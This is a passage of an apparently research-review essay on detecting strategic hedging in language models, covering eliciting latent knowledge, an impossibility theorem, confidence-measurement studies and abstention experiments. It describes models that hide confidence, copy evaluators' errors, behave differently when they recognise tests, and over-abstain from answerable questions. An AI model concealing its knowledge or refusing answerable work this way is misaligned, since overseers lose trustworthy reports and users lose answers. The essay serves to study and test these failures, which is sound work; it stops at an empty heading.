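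Offering both sides of a bet separates the unsure model from the confident one. Suppose a bet gains 1 point if it wins and loses half a point if it doesn't. The unsure model accepts the bet on either default or survival, since it expects to gain 0.25 points both ways. The confident model treats the half-point loss as 9.5 points, so it accepts the bet on default (0.95 − 0.475 = 0.475) but declines the bet on survival (0.05 − 9.025 = −8.975). A very high threshold therefore affects which bets a model accepts, unless the model also bets as though it believed the probability of default was 50%.

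Both versions of the argument rest on a shortage of information. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods. Planning works out what to do from a goal and a model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning works out an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of the world. The paper's own method works out a model of the world from an agent's behaviour and its goal. Each method needs two of behaviour, goal and world model to find the third, so a tester who has only the behaviour must guess at least one of the others.

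### Reporting what the evaluator would accept

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known statement of this problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that operates the locks and sensors of a vault to protect a diamond. Part of the system predicts what the camera will show after a given plan. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. A system that correctly predicts the picture in such a case must have represented the tampering in some way, and the problem is to train it to tell people about the tampering.

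An obvious approach is to add a component, the reporter, that answers questions about what is happening. Developers train it on simple cases where people know the answers, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the system has worked out into terms that people use. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so they score equally well in training. If the people labelling the training data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

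A human simulator would copy people's doubts as well as their errors. Suppose a company's accounts would leave a competent analyst undecided, but a model has calculated that default is 95% likely. A reporter that simulates the analyst would say it could go either way. This reply would greatly understate the model's confidence even if the reporter did not weigh the risk of being checked when it answered, because training had already rewarded it for giving answers that an evaluator would accept.

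Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if it has even one plausible failure. The human simulator is such a failure, but they don't argue that it is the more likely result. They find it plausible that training on simple cases would produce honest answers in harder ones, because direct translation may be the most natural way to use what the system has already worked out.

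### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this contrast as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from variables to the things they affect. The variables include facts about the world, the AI's decisions, and the score the AI is trained to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the AI has that variable's value when it decides.

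In the main example, an AI reads the temperature, rainfall and wind speed in a weather report and answers a question about the weather. The report doesn't record whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it. But sunshine has no direct effect on the training score, because developers can't base a reward directly on something they didn't observe.

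The diagrams also describe changes in the world. For example, if the wind gauge jams at zero, its reading no longer depends on the wind. An agent is robustly capable if it adopts the best possible policy after every such change. Once such an agent learned of the fault, it would ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

To define honesty, Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the real world and another for the agent's beliefs about it. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if, for every possible value *ŷ*,

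Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the agent observes),

where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own diagram. In other words, an honest agent gives its best guess. An answer is truthful if *Y* really has the value *y*. A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their rare mistakes.

If an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its best guess is always right, so developers can encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. But the reward comes from an evaluator, who can only compare the agent's answer with the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that gives the evaluator's guess instead of its own is called an evaluation simulator.

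If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns a higher score. The impossibility theorem covers a more favourable case, where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. It assumes the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, the strategy could produce any agent that does as well as possible in training. Such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator, so developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent.

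The proof compares a score for giving the true answer with a score for giving the evaluator's answer. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are best on both scores there. An agent that maximises agreement with the evaluator in every situation therefore does as well as possible in training on either score. In some situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong, and this agent would give the evaluator's wrong answer instead of its own best guess. A strategy that could produce any agent with the best training results could produce this one.

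Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty doesn't cover hedges, and they acknowledge that requests for a probability would need a different definition. A model that puts the probability of default at 55% and another that puts it at 95% would both honestly answer "default", and "hard to say" isn't among the possible answers.

Suppose developers train a model to state probabilities, scoring them by squared error on questions with known outcomes. A model that always reports its belief gets the best expected score. So does a model that reports its belief when someone will learn the outcome but says 50% when nobody will. Training can't separate the two models if it includes only questions with known outcomes. They would differ on questions whose outcomes nobody will learn, where label-free tests are most needed, although the hedging model would have to recognise those questions.

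The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. The doubtful assumption is indifference, meaning that training does not favour any agent over others that score equally well. It may do so, and it might favour honest agents if reporting a belief is simpler than modelling an evaluator. Developers who could show that training favours honest agents would avoid the theorem's conclusion, but they would need evidence about how training selects among agents with equal scores.

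### Evidence short of certainty

The theorem rules out certainty, which few tests provide, but a test can still be informative if most strategic hedgers imitate honest models imperfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all hedging models are honest and half are strategic, and that one in five of the strategic ones imitates an honest model perfectly. Honest models and perfect imitators pass a test 95% of the time, and the other strategic models pass 10% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is strategic from 50% to 22%. Passing more tests with similar pass rates would lower it further, but not below about 17%, because perfect imitators would pass as often as honest models.

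Perfect imitation is also hard. A model that claims a probability of 50% on one question has to answer many related questions as an honestly unsure model would, including when the company might default, what its bonds are worth, and how each new piece of evidence changes its estimates. A model that only repeated 50% would fail several consistency checks. The sceptical argument shows that a perfect imitator could exist, but gives no reason to think that training often produces one.

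A model that hedged everywhere would also fail to benefit from what it knows. Suppose it must choose between a plan that succeeds only if a company defaults and one that succeeds only if the company survives. If it acted on a correct belief that default was 95% likely, it would succeed 95% of the time. If it acted as though the chance were 50%, it might pick either plan, and picking at random would succeed half the time. Its chance of getting ten such choices about unrelated companies all right would be about 60% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. A model that does well at tasks like these must be acting on its knowledge.

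Richens and colleagues prove a precise version of this. Their agents pursue goals made up of several sub-goals in sequence. The procedure offers an agent a choice between two incompatible sequences, and the agent's action indicates which one it is more likely to complete. Many such choices reveal the probabilities with which the agent's actions lead to different outcomes. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success is at most a fraction *δ* below the best possible. The error in a recovered probability *P* is then at most

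√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

With *P* = 0.95 and *δ* = 0.04, the maximum error is about 0.16 for goals with 5 sub-goals and 0.045 for goals with 50.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that an agent's choices can reveal what it has learned even if it fails at some goals.

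The proof relies on the agent's success. Richens and colleagues also describe a version that assumes only that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the world. That version would recover 50% from the hedging model, because the model's behaviour is consistent with that figure. Requiring the model to succeed at tasks that depend on the true figure would expose the difference.

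These results don't transfer easily to a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, a tester may learn nothing about these probabilities even from perfect behaviour. Their main theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and can get from any state to any other, which doesn't fit the case of a single default two years away. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. A strategic hedger could also use its knowledge in one setting and hide it in another, so the tester still needs to find a task in which the model uses it.

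In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well past behaviour can predict an agent's actions in new environments, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. So a model's hedging on the 500 accounts is limited evidence about how it would trade the same companies' bonds.

### Assumptions that would separate the two models

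A tester who knows what a model stands to gain or lose can infer its belief from its bets. To do this, the tester must offer something the model values and be able to deliver it. Friedl and colleagues compare this with a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but the auctioneer has to hand over the object. Such a method gives a model a reason to be honest only where the reward applies. People who ask ordinary questions offer no such reward, but they still want honest answers.

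A tester could also assume that the model doesn't coordinate its behaviour across separate conversations. The tester could then ask in one conversation how likely a company is to default, and in another have the model set the interest rate for a loan to that company. But copies of a model share the same weights, so they can all follow a rule such as "treat default as 50% likely" without communicating. The tester therefore has to assume that the model won't recognise the loan task as part of the test.

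Santos-Grueiro calculates how much a model's behaviour can depend on recognising a test. Let *I* be the information, in natural units, that the visible cues give about whether a situation is a test or ordinary use, when the two are equally common. The probability of any behaviour can then differ between tests and ordinary use by at most √(2*I*). If the cues let a model guess correctly 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02, and its hedging rates can differ by at most about 20 percentage points. If the model can't tell the difference at all, it has to hedge equally often in both, and lose the benefit of its knowledge in ordinary use. It is difficult to build tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and to confirm that they contain no cues the tester has missed.

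A tester with access to a model's activations does not have to infer everything from its behaviour. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually recover what the models knew regardless of the answer they gave, which is encouraging. But these models were trained to give wrong answers in response to a name, which differs from hedging to avoid a penalty. A tester applying the method to a strategic hedger would have to assume that the probe measures the model's confidence, because there are no confirmed cases of strategic hedging to check it against.

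Learning some outcomes later is of limited help. If 475 of the 500 companies default, the tester knows that 50% was a poor estimate, but the honest model gave the same estimate. The outcomes show that the accounts may have contained useful information, but not that either model found it. Outcomes are more useful if the model is told beforehand that they will determine its score. If a model correctly estimates a 95% chance of default, reporting 95% gives an average squared error of 0.0475, while reporting 50% gives 0.25. A model optimising its score would therefore report 95%. The tester would have to wait for the outcomes and assume that the score influences the model's answers more than any incentive to hedge. Even then, an honest report on these questions would not guarantee one on questions whose outcomes nobody will learn.

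## Does a model have one stable confidence to report?

In the tests described so far, a tester compares two readings of a model's confidence, such as a stated probability and a bet, and looks for a motive when they differ. But there may be no motive. A model might put a company's chance of default at 60% when asked for a percentage, but call default "very likely" when asked for words. If small changes in the question can produce differences this large, the gap may be noise. A tester who always treated the higher reading as the model's belief and the lower one as a false report would then find strategic hedging in almost any model.

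Studies differ on how much a model's confidence depends on how it is asked. In the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single hidden number predicted sixteen different answers well. Studies that vary only the question or the surrounding text, mostly with much smaller models, tend to find less agreement among answers.

### The same question in several formats

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats for reporting confidence. In the first, a model gave a whole number from 0 to 100. In the second, it picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it decided whether to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The paper's standard for a single stable confidence was a correlation of at least 0.60 between formats. The number and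 the labels correlated at 0.126, the labels and the decision at 0.247, and the number and the decision at −0.069.

The numerical scale is partly to blame. Of 15,000 numerical answers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and numbers that vary so little can't track anything closely. The decisions are still odd, because under this scoring answering is the better choice at any confidence above two thirds, yet the model passed on 26.8% of the questions for which it had stated 90 or more. A model that hedges strategically might well state high confidence when nothing is at stake and decline to answer when errors lose points. But a model that wrote "95" out of habit and based its decisions on some better estimate would show the same pattern.

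*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 20 consistently gave more informative ratings than the usual scale from 0 to 100.

There is also evidence that stated confidence is stable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested seven versions of the request for confidence, with different number ranges, key words ("probability", "certainty", "confidence") and verbal scales. Stated confidence scored 0.913 for robustness across these versions, compared with 0.986 when the researchers reworded other parts of the prompt. This is compatible with the low correlations, since a model that gave about 95% in every format would presumably score as very robust even though its stated confidence provided no information about individual questions.

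*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) searched a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, for the internal components that inflate its stated confidence, then repeated the search with three rewordings of the question. Six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same, though the size of the measured effect varied about threefold. This suggests that a tendency to overstate confidence persists across wordings, which is different from having a settled belief about the question.

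Stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model is rating and how that answer is worded. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributed the same answer to either the model or the user, and models were more confident when it was presented as their own. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, supplied answers without naming a source. On trivia questions, writing a correct answer in the dataset's standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised stated confidence by 11 percentage points. Across four datasets, replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the right one raised it by only 6 points.

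### Token probability shifts too

The main experiment in Kim and Kang's paper shows that token probabilities, which a tester might read instead of the model's words, also depend on the prompt. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets, giving a best guess and the probability that it was right. They then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and measured the token probability of that same answer when it followed different pieces of text.

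The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Token probability was worse than stated confidence (AUROC 0.702) at ranking right answers above wrong ones with the bare question (0.568), but better with the original prompt (0.757). Changing the prompt also changed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower calibration error, with clear statistical support, in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

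A model that stated 45% would therefore seem to be hiding confidence if its token probability were 73% and bluffing if it were 15%, even though it gave the same answer both times. Most of the shift in token probability came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence in ranking answers. The shift was much smaller when models chose a letter from a list of options, so multiple-choice questions give a steadier reading.

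Even then, researchers have to choose whether to calculate confidence as the raw probability of the chosen letter or to divide that by the total probability of all the valid letters. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found that this choice changed calibration error by 0.149 on average, and in one case from 0.891 to 0.066.

### Words as a lossy channel

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 open models on ten tasks. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10. On the eight classification tasks, the researchers compared this rating with the token probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135.

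They describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, meaning that information is lost between the network and its words. If a model writes "9" whether its token probability is 0.70, 0.85 or 0.99, a reader can't tell which it was. Models whose ratings varied more tended to have ratings that correlated more strongly with token probabilities but were also further from them. Criticism, praise and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised stated confidence while weakening its relation to token probability. Telling models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

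A model's stated confidence does carry some information about whether its answer is correct. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes and 78.3% when each vote counted in proportion to the model's stated confidence.

The gap also has a consistent direction on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and their accuracy was 16% to 29%. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability. Asking for confidence in a second way did not change the direction for any model. Strategic hedging would have the opposite effect, pushing stated confidence below token probability. On easier tests, the direction was mixed.

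In their audit, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of the five datasets when given one paraphrase of the task. Researchers usually drop replies without a readable figure, but this rule could discard the hedges a tester is looking for, since a reply like "it is hard to say" contains no figure either.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Most hedges are phrases rather than numbers, so researchers need a way to compare phrasing with confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, split a response into assertions and have a judge model rate how decisive each one sounds, from 0 to 1. They then draw 20 more responses and estimate the model's confidence in each assertion from the share that support it. For a response with *N* assertions, faithfulness is

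*F* = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

A flat assertion (decisiveness 1) scores 0.4 if only 40% of the other responses support it. To score a whole dataset, researchers sort the responses into ten bands of confidence, average *F* within each band, and then average across the bands. This stops a model from scoring well just because most of its answers are confident.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets and found average scores between 0.36 and 0.54 with an ordinary prompt. They also tried several prompts that asked the models to express uncertainty, and the best of these gave averages between 0.50 and 0.62.

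A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence can score above 0.5, although 0.5 is usually read as the score for such a model. That reading is right for a model that always sounds certain. But if confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always sounds 50% sure scores higher, because it is off by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.5 for the model that always sounds certain.

| How the model words its answers | Faithfulness score |
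|---|---|
| Always certain | 0.50 |
| Always 80% sure | 0.66 |
| At random, evenly across the scale | 0.67 |
| Always 50% sure | 0.75 |
| Always matching its confidence | 1.00 |

The model that always answers 0.5, which passes many consistency checks, would therefore also beat most real models on faithfulness. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* improves the score by using bands that hold equal numbers of responses and cover only the range of confidence a model uses. This makes the estimate more stable, but a model that always hedges near the middle of that range would still score well. Measuring the correlation between decisiveness and confidence would expose constant hedging, because wording that never changes can't vary with confidence.

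The score also leaves out the plainest hedges, responses that decline to answer. Liu and colleagues exclude these because they contain no assertion to rate. Such responses made up at most 5% of the total in their experiments.

### Attempts to make words match confidence

*MetaFaith* is also the name of a prompting method. It adds a system prompt that describes the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedged language. The table shows average scores for four models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, often about obscure facts. The middle column shows scores for prompts that kept the hedging examples but dropped the description of the model.

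| Model | Simple request for uncertainty | Hedging examples only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

At least half of each gain came from the hedging examples alone. Some of it may reflect more hedging in general, since no score is above the 0.75 that a model could get by always hedging.

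Eikema and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled answers from the model, rewrote each one to include a hedge that matched its agreement with the other samples, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% agreement or "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and fine-tuned the model on the results. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

For the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, and reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two datasets not used in training. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. These scores are also close to 0.75, but the tuned model's wording varies. In the published examples, it describes its answer about one film's director as "very likely" and its answer about another's as "unlikely". The method probably shrinks the gap, though a correlation would be stronger evidence than the score.

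Neither method shows that a model bases its hedges on its own confidence. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. Training of this kind would still help a tester, because a strategic hedge is easier to notice in a model whose stated confidence normally matches how consistently its answers agree.

### Unmarked error is the commoner fault

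In *Wrong with Confidence*, about three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge. The share was high in all five models, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. If models often hid their confidence, hedges on right answers should instead be common. When a question lacked a necessary detail, models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

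The paper's figures imply that about 33% of all attempted answers were wrong and unhedged, and about 6% were right and hedged. Even if every hedge on a right answer were strategic, which is very unlikely, unhedged wrong answers would still be more than five times as common as those hedges.

This should lower a tester's initial estimate of how likely a hedge is to be strategic. Suppose a test flags 90% of strategic hedges and 10% of honest ones. If half of all hedges are strategic, a flagged hedge is strategic 90% of the time. If only 2% are, that drops to about 16%.

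Most benchmarks also reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that the only benchmark it surveyed that gives partial credit for "I don't know" may still rank that reply below a fair answer containing a fabrication.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) analyses when hiding confidence would pay. In its model, a user decides how to treat an AI agent after the agent reports high or low confidence in a task. Honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks and low confidence on hard ones. Hiding an easy task pays only if the user takes a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Let *h* be the share of honest agents, and let *a* and *b* be how often strategic agents report high confidence on easy and hard tasks. The condition is

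*h* + (1 − *h*)*a* ≤ (1 − *h*)*b*.

Since *b* − *a* can't exceed 1, *h* can be at most one half, so there must be at least as many strategic agents as honest ones. A checker who penalised only definite answers would give agents a different reason to under-report, so the result doesn't rule out strategic hedging under consistency checks. The questions in *Wrong with Confidence* carried no such penalty either, and hedging may be more common when there is one.

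### The pattern that would still count

Differences in a model's stated confidence across formats are weak evidence of strategic hedging, because noisy models show them too. Strategic hedging should make confidence lower in formats where someone can check the answer than in formats where nobody can.

Suppose a tester asks a model in five formats whether a company will default, and converts each answer to a probability. The tester tells the model that someone will compare its answers in the first three formats with its other answers, and that nobody will check the last two. The numbers are invented, and each is an average over repeated questions.

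| Format | Checked? | Random scatter | Strategic pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Yes | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Choice among ranges | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Series of bets | Yes | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Word scale | No | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Interest rate for a loan | No | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Both columns span 0.28 from lowest to highest. In the scatter column, the checked and unchecked formats both average 0.76. In the strategic column, the checked formats average 0.60 and the unchecked formats average 0.85.

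One such result is weak evidence, because if the five readings fell in random order, the three checked formats would be the lowest three one time in ten. Asking about more companies doesn't fully solve this, because a format can lower every answer for reasons unrelated to checks. For example, this model might express lower confidence in percentages than in words.

The tester should therefore rotate the checks, so that each format is checked for some companies and unchecked for others, and compare checked with unchecked answers within each format. If percentages average 0.58 when checked and 0.85 when unchecked, the format can't explain the drop. If percentages average 0.58 in both cases, and loan rates imply 0.86 in both, the model's answers differ widely between formats but show no sign of responding to the check.

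## What resampling and forced answers show after a hedge

A tester who suspects that a hedge hides an answer can remove the option to hedge. Suppose a model says it is hard to predict whether a company will default. The tester asks again in 20 fresh conversations, each time telling the model to pick "default" or "survival".

A tester can measure two properties of the forced answers. Concentration is how much they agree with one another, which the tester can measure without knowing the correct answers. Forced accuracy is the share that are correct. Measuring it requires known answers, so the tester has to use similar past questions and assume that the result also holds for the new ones.

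### Semantic entropy

The usual measure of concentration is semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sample several answers, group them by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. *HalluScan* (2026) uses a simple version based on counting,

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

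where *p*ₖ is the share of samples in group *k*.

If 18 of 20 samples agree and the other two share a different answer, *H* = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, which is about 0.33. (It is 0.39 if the other two also differ from each other.) If the 20 samples spread evenly over five answers, *H* = ln 5, or about 1.61. The effective number of answers, *e*^*H*, is easier to interpret, and is about 1.4 in the first case and 5 in the second. Entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, when only two answers are possible, so a tester shouldn't compare yes-or-no questions with open ones on this scale.

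### Forced choice and free abstention on the same questions

Kumaran and colleagues, whose two-stage rule separates confidence from threshold, ran the most complete experiment on declining to answer. They gave models 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four options and one right answer. In the first phase, the models had to choose an option, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded its confidence from token probabilities, which they had rescaled on a separate set of 1,000 questions to match its accuracy.

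In the second phase, the models could also decline to answer by choosing a fifth option. The prompt told them to be very careful, warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The warning was false, since every question had a correct option. GPT-4o now answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and declined 56.6%.

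We can use these figures to estimate GPT-4o's forced accuracy on the questions it declined. If its accuracy on the questions it answered was the same in both phases, those questions contributed 30.0 of the 63.7 percentage points in the first phase, and the declined questions contributed the other 33.7. Since the declined questions were 56.6% of the total, forced accuracy on them would be 33.7/56.6, or about 60%, compared with 25% for guessing.

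The assumption can't be exactly right, because GPT-4o's top choice among the four options changed between phases on 18% of the questions. But there is a lower limit that doesn't depend on it. Even if GPT-4o's first-phase answers were right on every question it later chose to answer, they must also have been right on at least 36% of the questions it later declined. The table shows the results of both calculations for all four models.

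| Model | Forced accuracy, all questions | Declined when allowed | Estimated forced accuracy on declined questions | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 60% | 36% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 66% | 61% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 59% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% or 31.2% | 50% or 43% | 0% |

(The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often Gemma declined to answer, so the table includes both.) DeepSeek is the clearest case, because it must have been able to answer at least 61% of the questions it declined.

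None of this shows concealment. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, so we would expect it to decline many questions on which it was 60% confident. That threshold was high, but the prompt had asked for caution. The false warning also gave the models an honest reason to doubt all four options. A model that chose the fifth option did not misreport its confidence, because it made no claim about it.

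The pattern of declines also fits honest uncertainty. A 10-point rise in GPT-4o's confidence lowered its chance of declining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty, the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia, or any feature of the question's wording. The models' preferences among the four options were also less stable on the questions they declined. DeepSeek kept the same top choice in both phases on 91.7% of the questions it answered but only 67.4% of those it declined. For Qwen, the figures were 90.4% and 76.7%. If these models had been hiding firm answers, their top choices should have been about as stable on both kinds of question.

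### Steering the decision to decline

The third phase tested whether confidence causes the decision to answer or decline. Kumaran and colleagues took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, Gemma strongly preferred its answer to declining, and on the other 25 it preferred its answer only slightly. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the activations while Gemma processed 500 other questions.

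Gemma declined about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. As Gemma answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Steering towards high confidence is in effect another way of forcing an answer. If steering didn't change the answers that Gemma was already giving, Gemma got about 51% of the additional questions right.

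The researchers then attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the option of declining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in policy, meaning how readily Gemma declined at a given confidence. The first figure probably overstates the role of belief, because their measure of confidence included the probability of the fifth option, which was to decline. It therefore partly measured the outcome it was meant to explain. The experiment is strong evidence that steering this direction controls declining, but weaker evidence that the direction represents Gemma's belief about the answer.

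Measured confidence only partly explained which questions Gemma declined. Activations recorded during the forced phase, when Gemma could not yet decline, predicted with an AUROC of 0.77 which questions it would later decline, even after the researchers controlled for its token probabilities and stated confidence. The researchers leave open what this extra signal is. It could be part of the model's confidence that neither measure captures, or a habit of declining certain kinds of question.

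### When declining makes a claim about confidence

In the fourth phase, models were instructed to answer only if they were more than *T*% confident, with *T* ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Declining under this instruction amounts to a claim that confidence is *T*% or lower.

GPT-4o declined more as *T* rose, but it was far too cautious. According to the fitted rule, when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it would decline half the time even if the prompt required only 46% confidence. For a model that followed the instruction exactly, that threshold would be 80%. DeepSeek came close at about 76%, while Qwen was at 67% and Gemma at 54%. Gemma hardly declined at all under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

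*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions when *T* was 10. With four options, the most likely one must have a probability of at least 25%, so a model that applied the instruction to its best answer would never have declined. Taken literally, those declines were false reports of low confidence. But wrong answers carried no penalty, and the prompt described declining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which may have made declining attractive. A model can therefore misreport its confidence without a strategic motive, because it follows a threshold badly.

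### Forced accuracy in other studies

In some settings, models decline questions because they would usually get them wrong. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained models to answer from retrieved documents and to reply "unknown" when the documents didn't contain the answer. When the researchers forced Qwen3-8B to answer the questions it had declined, it got 10.94% right, compared with 53.84% of those it hadn't declined.

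*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested three models on true-or-false logic problems. The models declined about a third of the problems when "Unknown" was an option. Without that option, they got about 66% of those problems right, and the paper concludes that the models could answer but were biased towards declining.

Forced accuracy needs a correction for guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions it declined and guesses among *m* options on the rest, its forced accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. With *m* = 2 and an accuracy of 66%, *k* is only 32%. The same formula gives 46% for GPT-4o's declined questions. The models may instead have been around 66% confident in every answer. Either way, declining was reasonable for a cautious model on most of these problems.

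The models' written reasoning provides more direct evidence of withheld answers. In 40.6% of the declined cases, the reasoning reached the correct conclusion before the model chose "Unknown". But in another 37.4% it reached a wrong one, so doubt about the conclusions was justified. When asked why they had declined, the models chose "objectively unanswerable" over their own inability at least 94.6% of the time. That explanation was false, since every problem had an answer, but it could have been an honest mistake.

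The study also has good evidence that models can decline out of habit. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" changed the rate at which models declined by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Models seem to have learned that an extra option next to "True" and "False" is for declining, whatever its name.

A model with low average accuracy can also still know some of the answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 checkpoints of small open models and added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". Average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. One model, OLMo 3, declined nearly all of 500 questions even when the stated threshold was only 50%. It got 32% right when it had to answer, so declining seems sensible on average, but the checkpoints could tell many of the easier questions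 from the harder ones. The researchers took each checkpoint's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, recalibrated it with known answers, and applied the 50% threshold themselves. They could then accept answers to 46% of the questions, compared with the 7% the checkpoints had answered, and 71% of the accepted answers were right.

### How common over-abstention is

Prompts that invite models to decline often produce over-abstention, where models decline questions they could have answered. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about a robot's surroundings. On one task, models declined as many as 75.9% of unanswerable questions when given such prompts, up from 28.6%, but the share of declines that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%.

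Without such prompts, the opposite fault seems more common. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. When the models declined to answer, they were generally right to, but they often answered when they should have declined. Extra training in reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may have changed.

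The Arctic science benchmark in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) has a design that would improve on the false warning in GPT-4o's prompt. Each question has two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Models can decline to answer either version. Declining the first is a false abstention, and answering the second is a false commitment. A tester using this design could truthfully warn a model that the right answer may be missing and still measure how often it declines when the right answer is there.

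### From agreement to belief

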